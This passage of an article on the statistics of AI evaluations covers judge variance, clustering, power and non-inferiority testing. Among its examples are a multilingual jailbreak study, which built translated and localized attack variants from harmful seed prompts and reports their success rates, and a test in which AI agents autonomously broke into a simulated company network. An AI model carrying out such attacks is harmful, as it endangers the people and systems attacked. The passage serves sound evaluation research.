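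The finding that the model was ahead probably still holds, because the lead is so large. If the gap varied between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, an interval based on the five cases would run from about 30 to 67 points. (With five cases, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96.) The standard deviation would have to reach 39 points for the interval to include zero. But the published margin of 10 points is too narrow for a claim about other cases.

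Another experiment used one model response to each of six diagnostic cases. The model led physicians with conventional resources by 20.2 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 40.9, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the two as performing comparably. If three responses per case had left the estimate unchanged and narrowed the interval as before, the interval would have run from about 8 to 32. Rerunning the model on the same six cases could therefore have made its lead statistically significant while adding little evidence about patients in general.

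Their emergency-room experiment has the opposite weakness, with 76 real patients but only two physicians. At the first stage, when a nurse assesses how urgently the patient needs care, OpenAI's o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians, an average lead of about 14 points. If physicians' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for a panel of two has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of physicians alone. The result is good evidence of how o1 compares with these two physicians on similar patients, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with physicians in general.

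### Graders

Open-ended answers need a grader, and graders differ in how strict they are. In the experiment with five management cases, two physicians graded the model's responses using an earlier trial's scoring guide, while the human scores came from that trial. The two graders agreed fairly well, but they may still have been more generous than the people who had graded the physicians, and any such difference would be part of the 48-point gap. The emergency-room experiment avoided this problem because the same two graders scored both sides without knowing which answers came from a model.

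Evaluators now often use another AI model, called a judge, as the grader. Messing measured how much the choice of judge and prompt matters in several applications. In two of them, a safety test and a rating of political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Three judges graded 141 responses from four models for safety. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Most responses were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about a small number of borderline ones. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary, but judge-related variation still made up 68 to 83% of the total when Messing left out any one judge.

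Adding items can't fix this, because the variance from judges shrinks only when more judges are added. Messing showed this in a simulation based on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), compared by AI judges instead of human voters. With 100 comparisons by one judge using one prompt, the ordinary 95% intervals were reasonably reliable. With 2,000, they contained the average result across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from one judge and prompt.

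These figures apply to single scores, and a difference between two models' scores can be less affected. If one judge grades both models equally strictly, the strictness cancels out. But a judge that favors one model can still distort the difference, and Messing notes that the analysis doesn't capture this kind of interaction.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, and then each model judged all the answers. Four of the judges put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2, by 0.11 to 0.19 points, but GPT-5.2 put its own answers ahead by 0.47. Qwen 2.5 7B came last by consensus but tied for first when it was the judge. Averaged over the five judges, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 is 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.13 if the judges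 are treated as a sample of possible judges.

Zhu and colleagues also calculate how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in a model's score. For GPT-5.2, with one answer per question and one judge, the variances between questions, between answers and in the residual add up to 1.27. Averaging over 80 questions reduces this to 0.016. The variance between judges is 0.34, and it isn't reduced because there is only one judge. The judge therefore accounts for about 95% of the uncertainty, and the figure is above 94% for all five models.

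Their remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each one grades an equal share of the answers and the differences in average strictness cancel out. This costs no more than using a single judge. They tested it by repeatedly drawing subsets of their data with five judgments per question, and checking how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Method | Top model differs from the panel's |
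|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Rotating judges | 20% |

On a test of mental health support, where the models were easier to tell apart, one judge picked the wrong model as best 20% of the time, and the other methods never did.

An evaluator who compares experts with a model can add a grader term to the earlier formula, equal to the variance in how much graders favor one side divided by the number of graders. This term is small only if there are several graders and they don't share a bias. Rotation can't remove a shared bias, since Zhu and colleagues measure success by agreement with the panel's own average. If AI judges tend to prefer answers written by AI, a larger panel will make the model's lead over the experts look more certain without making it more accurate. To detect this bias, the evaluator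 needs human experts to grade a sample of the same answers without knowing who wrote them.

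## Adjusting for observations that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that evaluators drew each item separately, but many tests contain groups of related items. A reading test, for example, may ask several questions about the same passage. If the passage suits system A, A tends to do well on all the questions about it. Five questions about one passage therefore provide less information than five questions about five different passages. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

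Clusters are common in AI evaluation:

- DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests, have several questions about each passage.
- MGSM contains the same school mathematics problems in ten languages.
- A coding test may include several versions of one task.
- Safety testers often build hundreds of attacks from one harmful request, called a seed prompt.
- In an uplift trial, one participant may complete many tasks.

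Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so pooling them as if they were independent is the same mistake.

### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that allows for any pattern of correlation within a cluster, but assumes that different clusters are independent. To calculate it for a single score, the analyst subtracts the overall average from every mark, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. With n for the number of items in the whole test:

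clustered standard error = √( sum of the squared cluster totals ) / n

Squaring the total deviation in a cluster, instead of squaring each deviation separately, adds the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the cluster. A product is positive if the model did better than average on both items or worse than average on both. If the items are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model's marks within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

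For a paired comparison, the analyst does the same with the differences between the two systems' marks. Suppose A's average lead is 0.08 per question. On one five-question passage, only A is right on two questions and the systems agree on the other three, so the deviations from that average add up to 2 − 5 × 0.08, or 1.6, and the square is 2.56. On another five-question passage, each system is the only one right on one question and they agree on the other three, so the deviations add up to −0.4 and the square is 0.16. If A's wins tend to fall on the same passages, more passages have large totals like the first, and the standard error rises.

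Difficulty that both systems share still cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the difference needs adjusting only if some passages suit one system better than the other. This adjustment can therefore be much smaller than the one for either score alone.

Adjusting for clustering can change whether a lead is statistically significant, as in Miller's invented comparison of the models Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on the 2,500 questions of MGSM. Treating the questions as independent, and using Miller's correlation between the models, gives a standard error of about 0.9 points and a p-value of about 0.004. But the questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller's clustered standard error, which accounts for this, is 1.7 points and gives a p-value of about 0.11.

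### The design effect

A reader without item-level results can use a simpler formula. If every cluster has m items, and any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When clusters have m items each and items in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent, because each item has m − 1 neighbors and each neighbor adds ρ. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor, which economists call the Moulton factor. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) warns that ignoring it can lead to enormous mistakes when clusters are large, even if the correlation is tiny. With 100 items per cluster, a correlation of 0.02 nearly triples the variance.

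Suppose the 300 questions that A and B answered come from 60 passages with five questions each, and the differences between the systems have a correlation of 0.3 within passages. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the 300 questions provide about as much information as 136 independent ones. The standard error of A's lead rises from 3.0 to 4.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval, which was 2.1 to 13.9 points, becomes −0.8 to 16.8. The p-value is now 0.07, so the 8-point lead is no longer significant. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.009 because it treats the 84 discordant questions as independent.

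If a report doesn't give the correlation, a reader can try several values:

| Correlation within passages | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 13.9 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 15.0 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 | −0.8 to 16.8 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | −2.3 to 18.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.8 | −5.2 to 21.2 | 0.24 |

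A's lead is significant only if the correlation is below about 0.21.

### How much clustering matters on real tests

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below, which is not from Miller, shows the correlation that would produce each ratio if all the clusters in a test were the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
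|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The ratios differ partly because the clusters differ in size. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, MGSM has 10 versions of each problem, and RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage. If all three tests had MGSM's correlation of 0.28, the ratios would be about 2.3 for DROP and 1.3 for RACE-H. The actual ratio is higher for DROP and lower for RACE-H, so questions about the same DROP passage seem to be more alike than ten translations of one problem, and questions about the same RACE-H passage less alike. DROP's ratio may somewhat overstate how alike its questions are, because a few passages with very many questions would also raise it.

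DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth only about 1,000 independent questions, compared with about 2,900 for RACE-H. Miller therefore suggests that developers report the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Miller also concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow because they ignore clustering.

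### Choosing the level

Items often belong to several groups at once. A question may belong to a passage, the passage to a topic, and the topic to a subject. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right level for clustering standard errors depends on how researchers drew the sample and how treatment was assigned, not on whether results within a group are correlated.

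Suppose an evaluator draws 300 questions at random from a large pool that covers 20 topics. The evaluator shouldn't cluster by topic, because each question was a separate random draw. This holds even though the model will do better on some topics than on others, which makes its marks within a topic correlated. Now suppose the evaluator first picks 20 topics at random out of several hundred and then takes 15 questions from each. Another draw would have produced different topics, so the evaluator should cluster by topic. As Abadie and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the data alone whether the sampling was clustered, so evaluators have to report how they collected the items.

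In a trial, researchers should cluster by the unit they assigned to have the model or not. That unit is the team if they assigned whole teams, and the person if they assigned individuals who each completed several tasks, as in the novice biology study retested later.

Clustering standard errors whenever it makes a difference, as some analysts do in the belief that it is harmless, can make them much too large. Abadie and colleagues used US census data on 2.6 million people to estimate how much more people with some college education earn. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. But the data included every state, so the selection of states added no uncertainty. Their own method, which takes this into account, gave 0.0035, about three times the ordinary standard error but only about an eighth of the clustered one.

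MacKinnon and colleagues start from a statistical model of the results, in which correlation within groups does matter, and their advice is more cautious. They discuss two common rules of thumb, using the broadest feasible groups or using whichever level gives the largest standard error. They warn that clustering too finely produces many false positives, and that this gets worse as the sample grows if the number of clusters stays the same. Clustering too broadly wastes information and leaves few clusters.

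The two approaches give the same answer for passages, translations and seed prompts, because the test contains only a small sample of the possible ones. They can give different answers for broad categories such as the 57 subjects in MMLU, where clustering by subject is necessary only for a claim about new subjects.

An evaluator doesn't need a separate adjustment for each smaller group inside a cluster. If a model answers every question four times and the questions come from passages, clustering by passage also accounts for the repeated answers.

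### Attacks built from the same seed prompt

Safety tests can have very large clusters. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, and produced up to 15 variants of each request in each of 60 languages, for a total of up to 180,000 prompts.

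The open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 13.5% to 13.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole seed prompts, each with all its variants, instead of individual prompts. Their interval is wider, at 12.2% to 15.2%. Chandrahas includes the same method in the evalci library for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers.

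Their results also show directly that related prompts succeed or fail together. In a second test, they filled each sentence template with up to five different sets of details. For Apertus-70B, every version worked as an attack for 5.8% of the templates, compared with the 0.14% expected if the versions had succeeded independently.

The wider interval for Olmo implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between variants of one seed prompt. But each seed's cluster contains up to 900 prompts, so the 180,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. As clusters grow, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches the number of clusters divided by the correlation, which here is 200/0.1, or 2,000. Only new seed prompts would raise that limit, so adding more translations would hardly help.

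The cluster bootstrap doesn't work when no attack succeeds, because redrawing from a set of refusals can only produce refusals. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests, and its reported interval is 0.0% to 0.0%. With 200 requests, a true rate of nearly 2% would still be compatible with that result.

Neuwinger and colleagues used a different unit, the language, when they compared ordinary translations with attacks that mention local groups, places or events. They calculated one difference per language and tested the 58 differences. For Apertus-8B, the localized attacks succeeded 2.25 points more often (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 3.24, p < 0.001). But the attacks in all 58 languages come from the same seed prompts, so the languages aren't independent samples of harmful requests. The test supports a claim about other languages with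 these seeds, but not about new seeds.

The seed-based intervals are much wider, at 8.4% to 16.5% for localized attacks and 8.4% to 11.9% for translated ones. They imply standard errors of about 2.1 and 0.9 points. Even if the two rates have a correlation of 0.7, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a p-value of about 0.16. For Apertus-70B, by contrast, localization cut the success rate from 13.0% to 6.0%, and the two seed-based intervals don't overlap. That difference would probably hold for new seeds.

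### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is reliable only with many clusters, however many items they contain. With few clusters, it tends to be too small because the formula measures deviations from the sample average, which is closer to the data than the true average is. For G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance. The estimate also varies widely from sample to sample. With five clusters, it depends on only five numbers, and if those happen to be similar, the standard error will be far too low.

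The table shows how much this matters if clusters are the same size and their totals follow a bell curve. The false-positive rate is for an analyst who uses the uncorrected formula and the usual multiplier of 1.96.

| Clusters | False-positive rate | Correction to the standard error | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | +12% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10% | +5% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | +3% | 2.09 |
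| 60 | 6% | +1% | 2.00 |

The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and take the interval's multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Most statistical software makes the first correction automatically, but Miller's formula omits it. With the 60 passages, the two corrections barely change the interval for A's lead, which becomes −1.0 to 17.0 points.

Analysts can get the same result by reducing each cluster to one value. For A and B, they average the five differences for each passage and run an ordinary t-test on the 60 averages. With the assumed correlation, these averages have a standard deviation of about 35 points, and dividing by √60 gives a standard error of 4.5 points, as before. This method is easy to explain and hard to get wrong. If clusters differ in size, though, it gives a passage with two questions as much weight as one with thirty,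 so the average may differ from the published score.

Unequal clusters make the other methods less reliable too. If one passage supplies half the questions, the result depends heavily on that passage, and even the t multiplier can be too small. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest recalculating the result with each cluster left out in turn. A large change means the omitted cluster dominates the result. The recalculated results also give a jackknife standard error, which in simulations typically produced more reliable tests than the usual formula.

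MacKinnon and colleagues recommend also using the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. It randomly flips the signs of whole clusters to build artificial data sets in which the null hypothesis is true, and checks how often they produce a result as extreme as the real one. For A and B, this amounts to the paired permutation test, except that it swaps their marks one whole passage at a time instead of one question at a time.

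Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs. Even if A leads in all five, two of the 32 patterns are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value can't be below 0.0625. At least six clusters are needed to reach 0.05 with this method.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) propose a Bayesian alternative, which combines the data with a starting assumption about which scores are plausible. Their model gives each cluster its own success rate and estimates how much these rates vary around the overall score. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. On the smaller tests, intervals based on Miller's clustered formula contained the true score too rarely, while the Bayesian intervals contained it at close to the intended rate at every test size.

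The comparison favored the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data that didn't match their starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the standard ones. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered questions and didn't test the wild cluster bootstrap, so their results don't show whether the bootstrap or the Bayesian method is better for a small test.

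## Judging small studies and planning adequate ones

Some studies have only a handful of observations, even before adjusting for clustering. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic gave six two-person teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models and had access to Mythos 5. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Outside experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

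### Counting the possible rankings

With six teams, a reader can work out by hand how easily luck could produce this result. An exact test lists every possible outcome and does not assume that the data follow a bell curve. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six places go to the generalists. If the two kinds of team are equally good, all 20 are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.05.

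In the most extreme ranking, the generalists take the top three places. The two-sided p-value also includes the opposite ranking, in which the specialists take the top three, so it is 2/20, or 0.10. No result of this exercise could therefore have been significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

The actual result was less extreme. The generalists took first and second place, and their third team came fourth, fifth or sixth. A rank-sum test adds up the generalists' places and counts how many of the 20 rankings give a total at least as low:

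| Generalists' places | Total | Rankings at least as extreme | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 9 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The one-sided p-value is between 0.10 and 0.35, so there is little evidence that the generalists were better. The second grading criterion adds less evidence than it seems to, because the graders applied both criteria to the same six plans.

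Anthropic, though, claims that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, and failing to find a gap doesn't show that none exists. Suppose specialist teams are better by half the standard deviation between teams, so that a specialist team beats a generalist one 64% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the generalists would still take the top two places about 9% of the time, compared with 20% if there were no gap. If specialists were better by a full standard deviation, this would happen only 3% of the time. The exercise is therefore some evidence against a large specialist advantage, but it barely helps distinguish a modest one from none. To show that a gap is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test and many more teams.

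The word "nullified" also implies that specialists would have been ahead without the model. All six teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure that. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but this estimate of time saved doesn't show how much better the specialists' plans would have been. To test the claim, Anthropic would also need specialist and generalist teams without the model, and would have to compare the gap between specialists and generalists with and without it.

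Four teams on each side would be the smallest equal-sized design that could reach two-sided significance. There are 70 possible rankings, so p would be 0.03 if all four teams of one kind beat all four of the other.

### When a few runs are enough

A small sample can provide strong evidence if the difference is extreme. Suppose one model succeeds in five of five attempts and another in none of five. Fisher's exact test treats the total of five successes as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would give them all to the same model. There are 252 ways to distribute five successes over ten attempts, and in two of them one model gets all five, so p is 2/252, or about 0.008.

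The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a result on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

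Chance variation between runs can't explain the gap. The p-value for Sol against GPT-6.2 Astra would be 0.011 if Sol had made only two attempts, and below one in a million if it had made 12. For GPT-6 Astra against two failed attempts, the p-value would be 0.013, or 0.033 if the interrupted run counted as a failure.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their success rates can't show which is better. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, with median costs of $168 and $429. A rank-sum test on the 23 run times would show whether the newer model is reliably faster. The five hours in the headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run out of 12, about a third of its median.

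The AI Security Institute found that, on an earlier and easier network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37. With ten runs per model, the difference has to be very large to be strong evidence that one model is better.

### What one network leaves untested

One success is enough to show that a model can break into a hardened network where nobody deliberately left a way in. But the runs don't establish that Astra is better than Sol at attacking networks in general, because they all took place on one network. If breaking into that network depends on one step that Astra can do and Sol can't, the score will be 12 to 0 every time the Institute repeats the test, even if the models are much closer on other networks.

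The network also differs from real ones. As Thesis9 explains, it had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the Institute intended. The Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions can do. Sol's failures are harder to interpret than Astra's successes because, as the Institute notes, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (units of text) or different prompts.

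Two of the models have been compared on many targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead is 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 31 from an unpaired test that treats the challenges as independent. This is better evidence that GPT-6 Astra is ahead across different targets, and a more useful estimate of its lead, which is large but far smaller than 100% against 0%.

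### Intervals for small samples and extreme scores

The usual confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, doesn't work for a result like 12 out of 12. The estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though twelve successes don't prove that a model will never fail.

The approximation is also poor when the score is close to 0 or 1. The possible results are then lopsided around the true rate, and the estimated standard error is smallest when the score is most extreme. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% and an evaluator runs it 12 times. The nominal 95% interval will contain 90% only about 71% of the time, mainly because the model has a 28% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

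Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred, where it usually makes error bars much too small. A simple replacement is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96:

Wilson interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

This interval contains every possible true rate that a z-test wouldn't reject, when the test calculates the standard error from that rate instead of from the observed score. In the example with a 90% success rate, the interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time.

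There are two other common choices. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval never falls below 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval can start from the assumption that all success rates are equally plausible. The table compares the methods on Mythos 5's 2 successes on ten pathogens, treated as a sample, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs:

| Method | 2 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
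|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −5% to 45% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 6% to 51% | 76% to 100% |
| Exact | 3% to 56% | 74% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 6% to 52% | 75% to 100% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the first row.

For the difference between two independent success rates, Newcombe's method combines their Wilson intervals. If A's rate is higher, the lower limit is:

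difference − √( (A's rate − A's lower limit)² + (B's upper limit − B's rate)² )

For five out of five against none out of five, this gives a difference of 39 to 100 points. The evidence for some difference is strong, but five runs each are too few to estimate its size precisely. For 6 out of 10 against 3 out of 10, with the matching formula for the upper limit, the interval runs from −12 to 60 points.

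Safety tests often find no failures. When n independent runs produce none, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 such runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

### How many items a study needs

Before running a study, an evaluator can calculate how large it must be. Miller gives a formula for a paired comparison. At the 0.05 level and with 80% power, it is:

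n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the true difference the evaluator wants to detect, and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.85. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the study needs about a third more items.

V is the variance across items of the true gap between the models, plus each model's run-to-run variance divided by its number of answers per item. Evaluators can estimate all three terms from earlier data if the models answered each item more than once. For clustered questions, Miller replaces each term with a clustered version and advises drawing whole clusters for any pilot sample.

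If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study has an 80% chance of finding:

d = 2.80 × √( V / n )

The square root is the standard error of the difference, so a reader can multiply it by 2.8 to find the minimum detectable effect of any published comparison. In the earlier example of six experts and one model run on 100 items, the standard error was 6.7 points, so a study like that would probably miss any true difference smaller than about 19 points.

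Miller's worked example uses a target difference of 3 points and a V of 1/9, which gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the example that understates the gain from pairing. The correct value, 1/12, gives 727 questions.

Both figures assume scores without run-to-run variation, such as averages over very many answers. Most evaluators have much noisier data. For two models that score about 50% and answer each question once, Wang's rule gives a V of about 0.25, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,200 questions.

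When no more questions are available, collecting more answers to each one lets a study detect smaller differences. With 198 questions and one answer each, Miller calculates a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5 points.

For systems A and B, V is 0.2736, so detecting a true lead of 8 points would take 7.85 × 0.2736 / 0.08², or 336 independent questions. But the questions come in passages of five, with a design effect of 2.2. The requirement rises to about 740 questions in 148 passages, well over twice the 300 questions in 60 passages that the evaluator used. The table shows other differences, with V held constant:

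| True lead | Independent questions | Questions in passages of five | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,386 | 5,250 | 1,050 |
| 5 points | 859 | 1,890 | 378 |
| 8 points | 336 | 740 | 148 |
| 12 points | 149 | 330 | 66 |

The existing test had a minimum detectable effect of 12.5 points. If A's true lead is 8 points, the test had only a 43% chance of detecting it.

An evaluator should set the target difference to the smallest one that would matter for a decision, without looking at the observed gap. Power calculated from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value, which determines it. The formula also works for trials with people. V is then the variance of individual scores, doubled if there are two separate groups of n people each.

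### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power causes a second problem besides missed differences. When an underpowered study does find a significant result, the estimate is usually too large.

If A's true lead is only 4 points, the test with 60 passages, which has a standard error of 4.5 points, will find a significant lead for A only when the measured lead is at least 8.8 points, more than twice the true lead. This happens about 14% of the time, and the measured lead then averages 11 points, nearly three times the true one. In a study with 80% power, significant results exceed the true difference by only about 12% on average.

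The exaggeration becomes a problem when people publish or remember only the significant results. It can also undermine replications. An evaluator who plans one around an inflated 11-point lead will use far too few questions to detect the real 4-point lead, and may then conclude that the lead has disappeared.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The strongest of several results is likely to have been inflated by luck. Anthropic says the exercise with six teams produced the strongest signal of any single evaluation for CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had also run red-teaming exercises, uplift trials and automated tests. Even if the underlying effects were all the same, one result would have looked strongest, and small studies are the most likely to produce it because their results vary most.

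When a report contains several tests, an analyst can correct for their number. Holm's method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the p-value in position k with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the last position that passes and accepts everything up to that point. The two methods give different results for these five invented p-values:

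| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four results are significant. Three remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and two after Holm. Holm limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, so it suits a few main claims. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, so it suits searching many measures for ones worth following up. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

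Correction also reduces power, which is a particular problem in safety testing. Suppose a developer checks 40 measures for signs that a new model has become less safe, and each test has an 80% chance, before correction, of detecting a decline of a given size. If only one measure has declined by that much, Holm's first threshold of 0.00125 reduces the chance of detecting it to about 34%. Treating every result that is significant before correction as a reason to collect more data would be safer.

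### Deciding the analysis in advance

These corrections work only if the analyst counts every comparison, including the ones that looked uninteresting. Readers can check this only if the evaluator wrote down the plan beforehand, a practice called preregistration. A useful plan names the main outcome, the sample size, the test, the smallest difference that matters and the rules for excluding data.

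The cyber-range test shows why exclusion rules belong in the plan. It is reasonable to exclude a run that an infrastructure fault interrupted, but readers have more reason to trust the exclusion if the evaluator set the rule before knowing which model it would affect. For the six-team exercise, a plan could have specified how large a lead the specialists would need for Anthropic to conclude that they still had an advantage.

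The plan should also specify when data collection ends. An evaluator who tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of about 14%. Evaluators who want to test early can use a sequential design, which sets stricter thresholds for the interim tests. If the subject is hazardous, a developer can deposit the plan with an outside evaluator before the study and publish a version without the sensitive details.

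## Showing that a model is safer or no riskier than its baseline

To show that a new model is no riskier than its baseline, a developer has to say how large an increase in risk would be acceptable and then rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference between the two models is not enough. Small tests rarely find a significant difference even when the new model is worse, so a developer could meet that standard most easily by collecting very little data.

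### Three claims and their tests

Let d be the new model's safety score minus the old model's, so that a positive d means the new model is safer. Let m be the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that would still be acceptable. The developer can then make any of these claims:

| Claim | What the data must rule out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Safer (superiority) | No improvement | The 95% interval for d lies above 0 |
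| No worse (non-inferiority) | A worsening of m or more | The 90% interval for d lies above −m |
| Equivalent | A difference of m or more in either direction | The 90% interval for d lies between −m and m |

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the true difference falls below its lower end in 5% of studies. Many medical trials use the stricter 95% interval for non-inferiority.

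The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a worsening of m and one against an improvement of m. With s for the standard error of d, both of these z-scores must exceed 1.645:

(d + m) / s and (m − d) / s

This gives the same result as checking the 90% interval. The analyst doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the model has to pass both.

The table shows five invented results, in percentage points, with a margin of 2 points:

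| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Shown safer | Shown no worse | Shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| +1.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 4.0 | No | Yes | No |
| +0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −4.6 to 3.6 | No | No | No |
| −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.7 to −0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The differences of +0.2 and −0.5 are both far from significant (p = 0.80 and p = 0.84), but the data behind +0.2 show equivalence, while the data behind −0.5 can't rule out a 4-point decline. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't prove any of the three claims by itself. With the difference of −1.0, the new model is significantly less safe (p = 0.01), but the decline is very probably smaller than the largest decline the developer had said it would accept.

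### Setting the margin from the harm it allows

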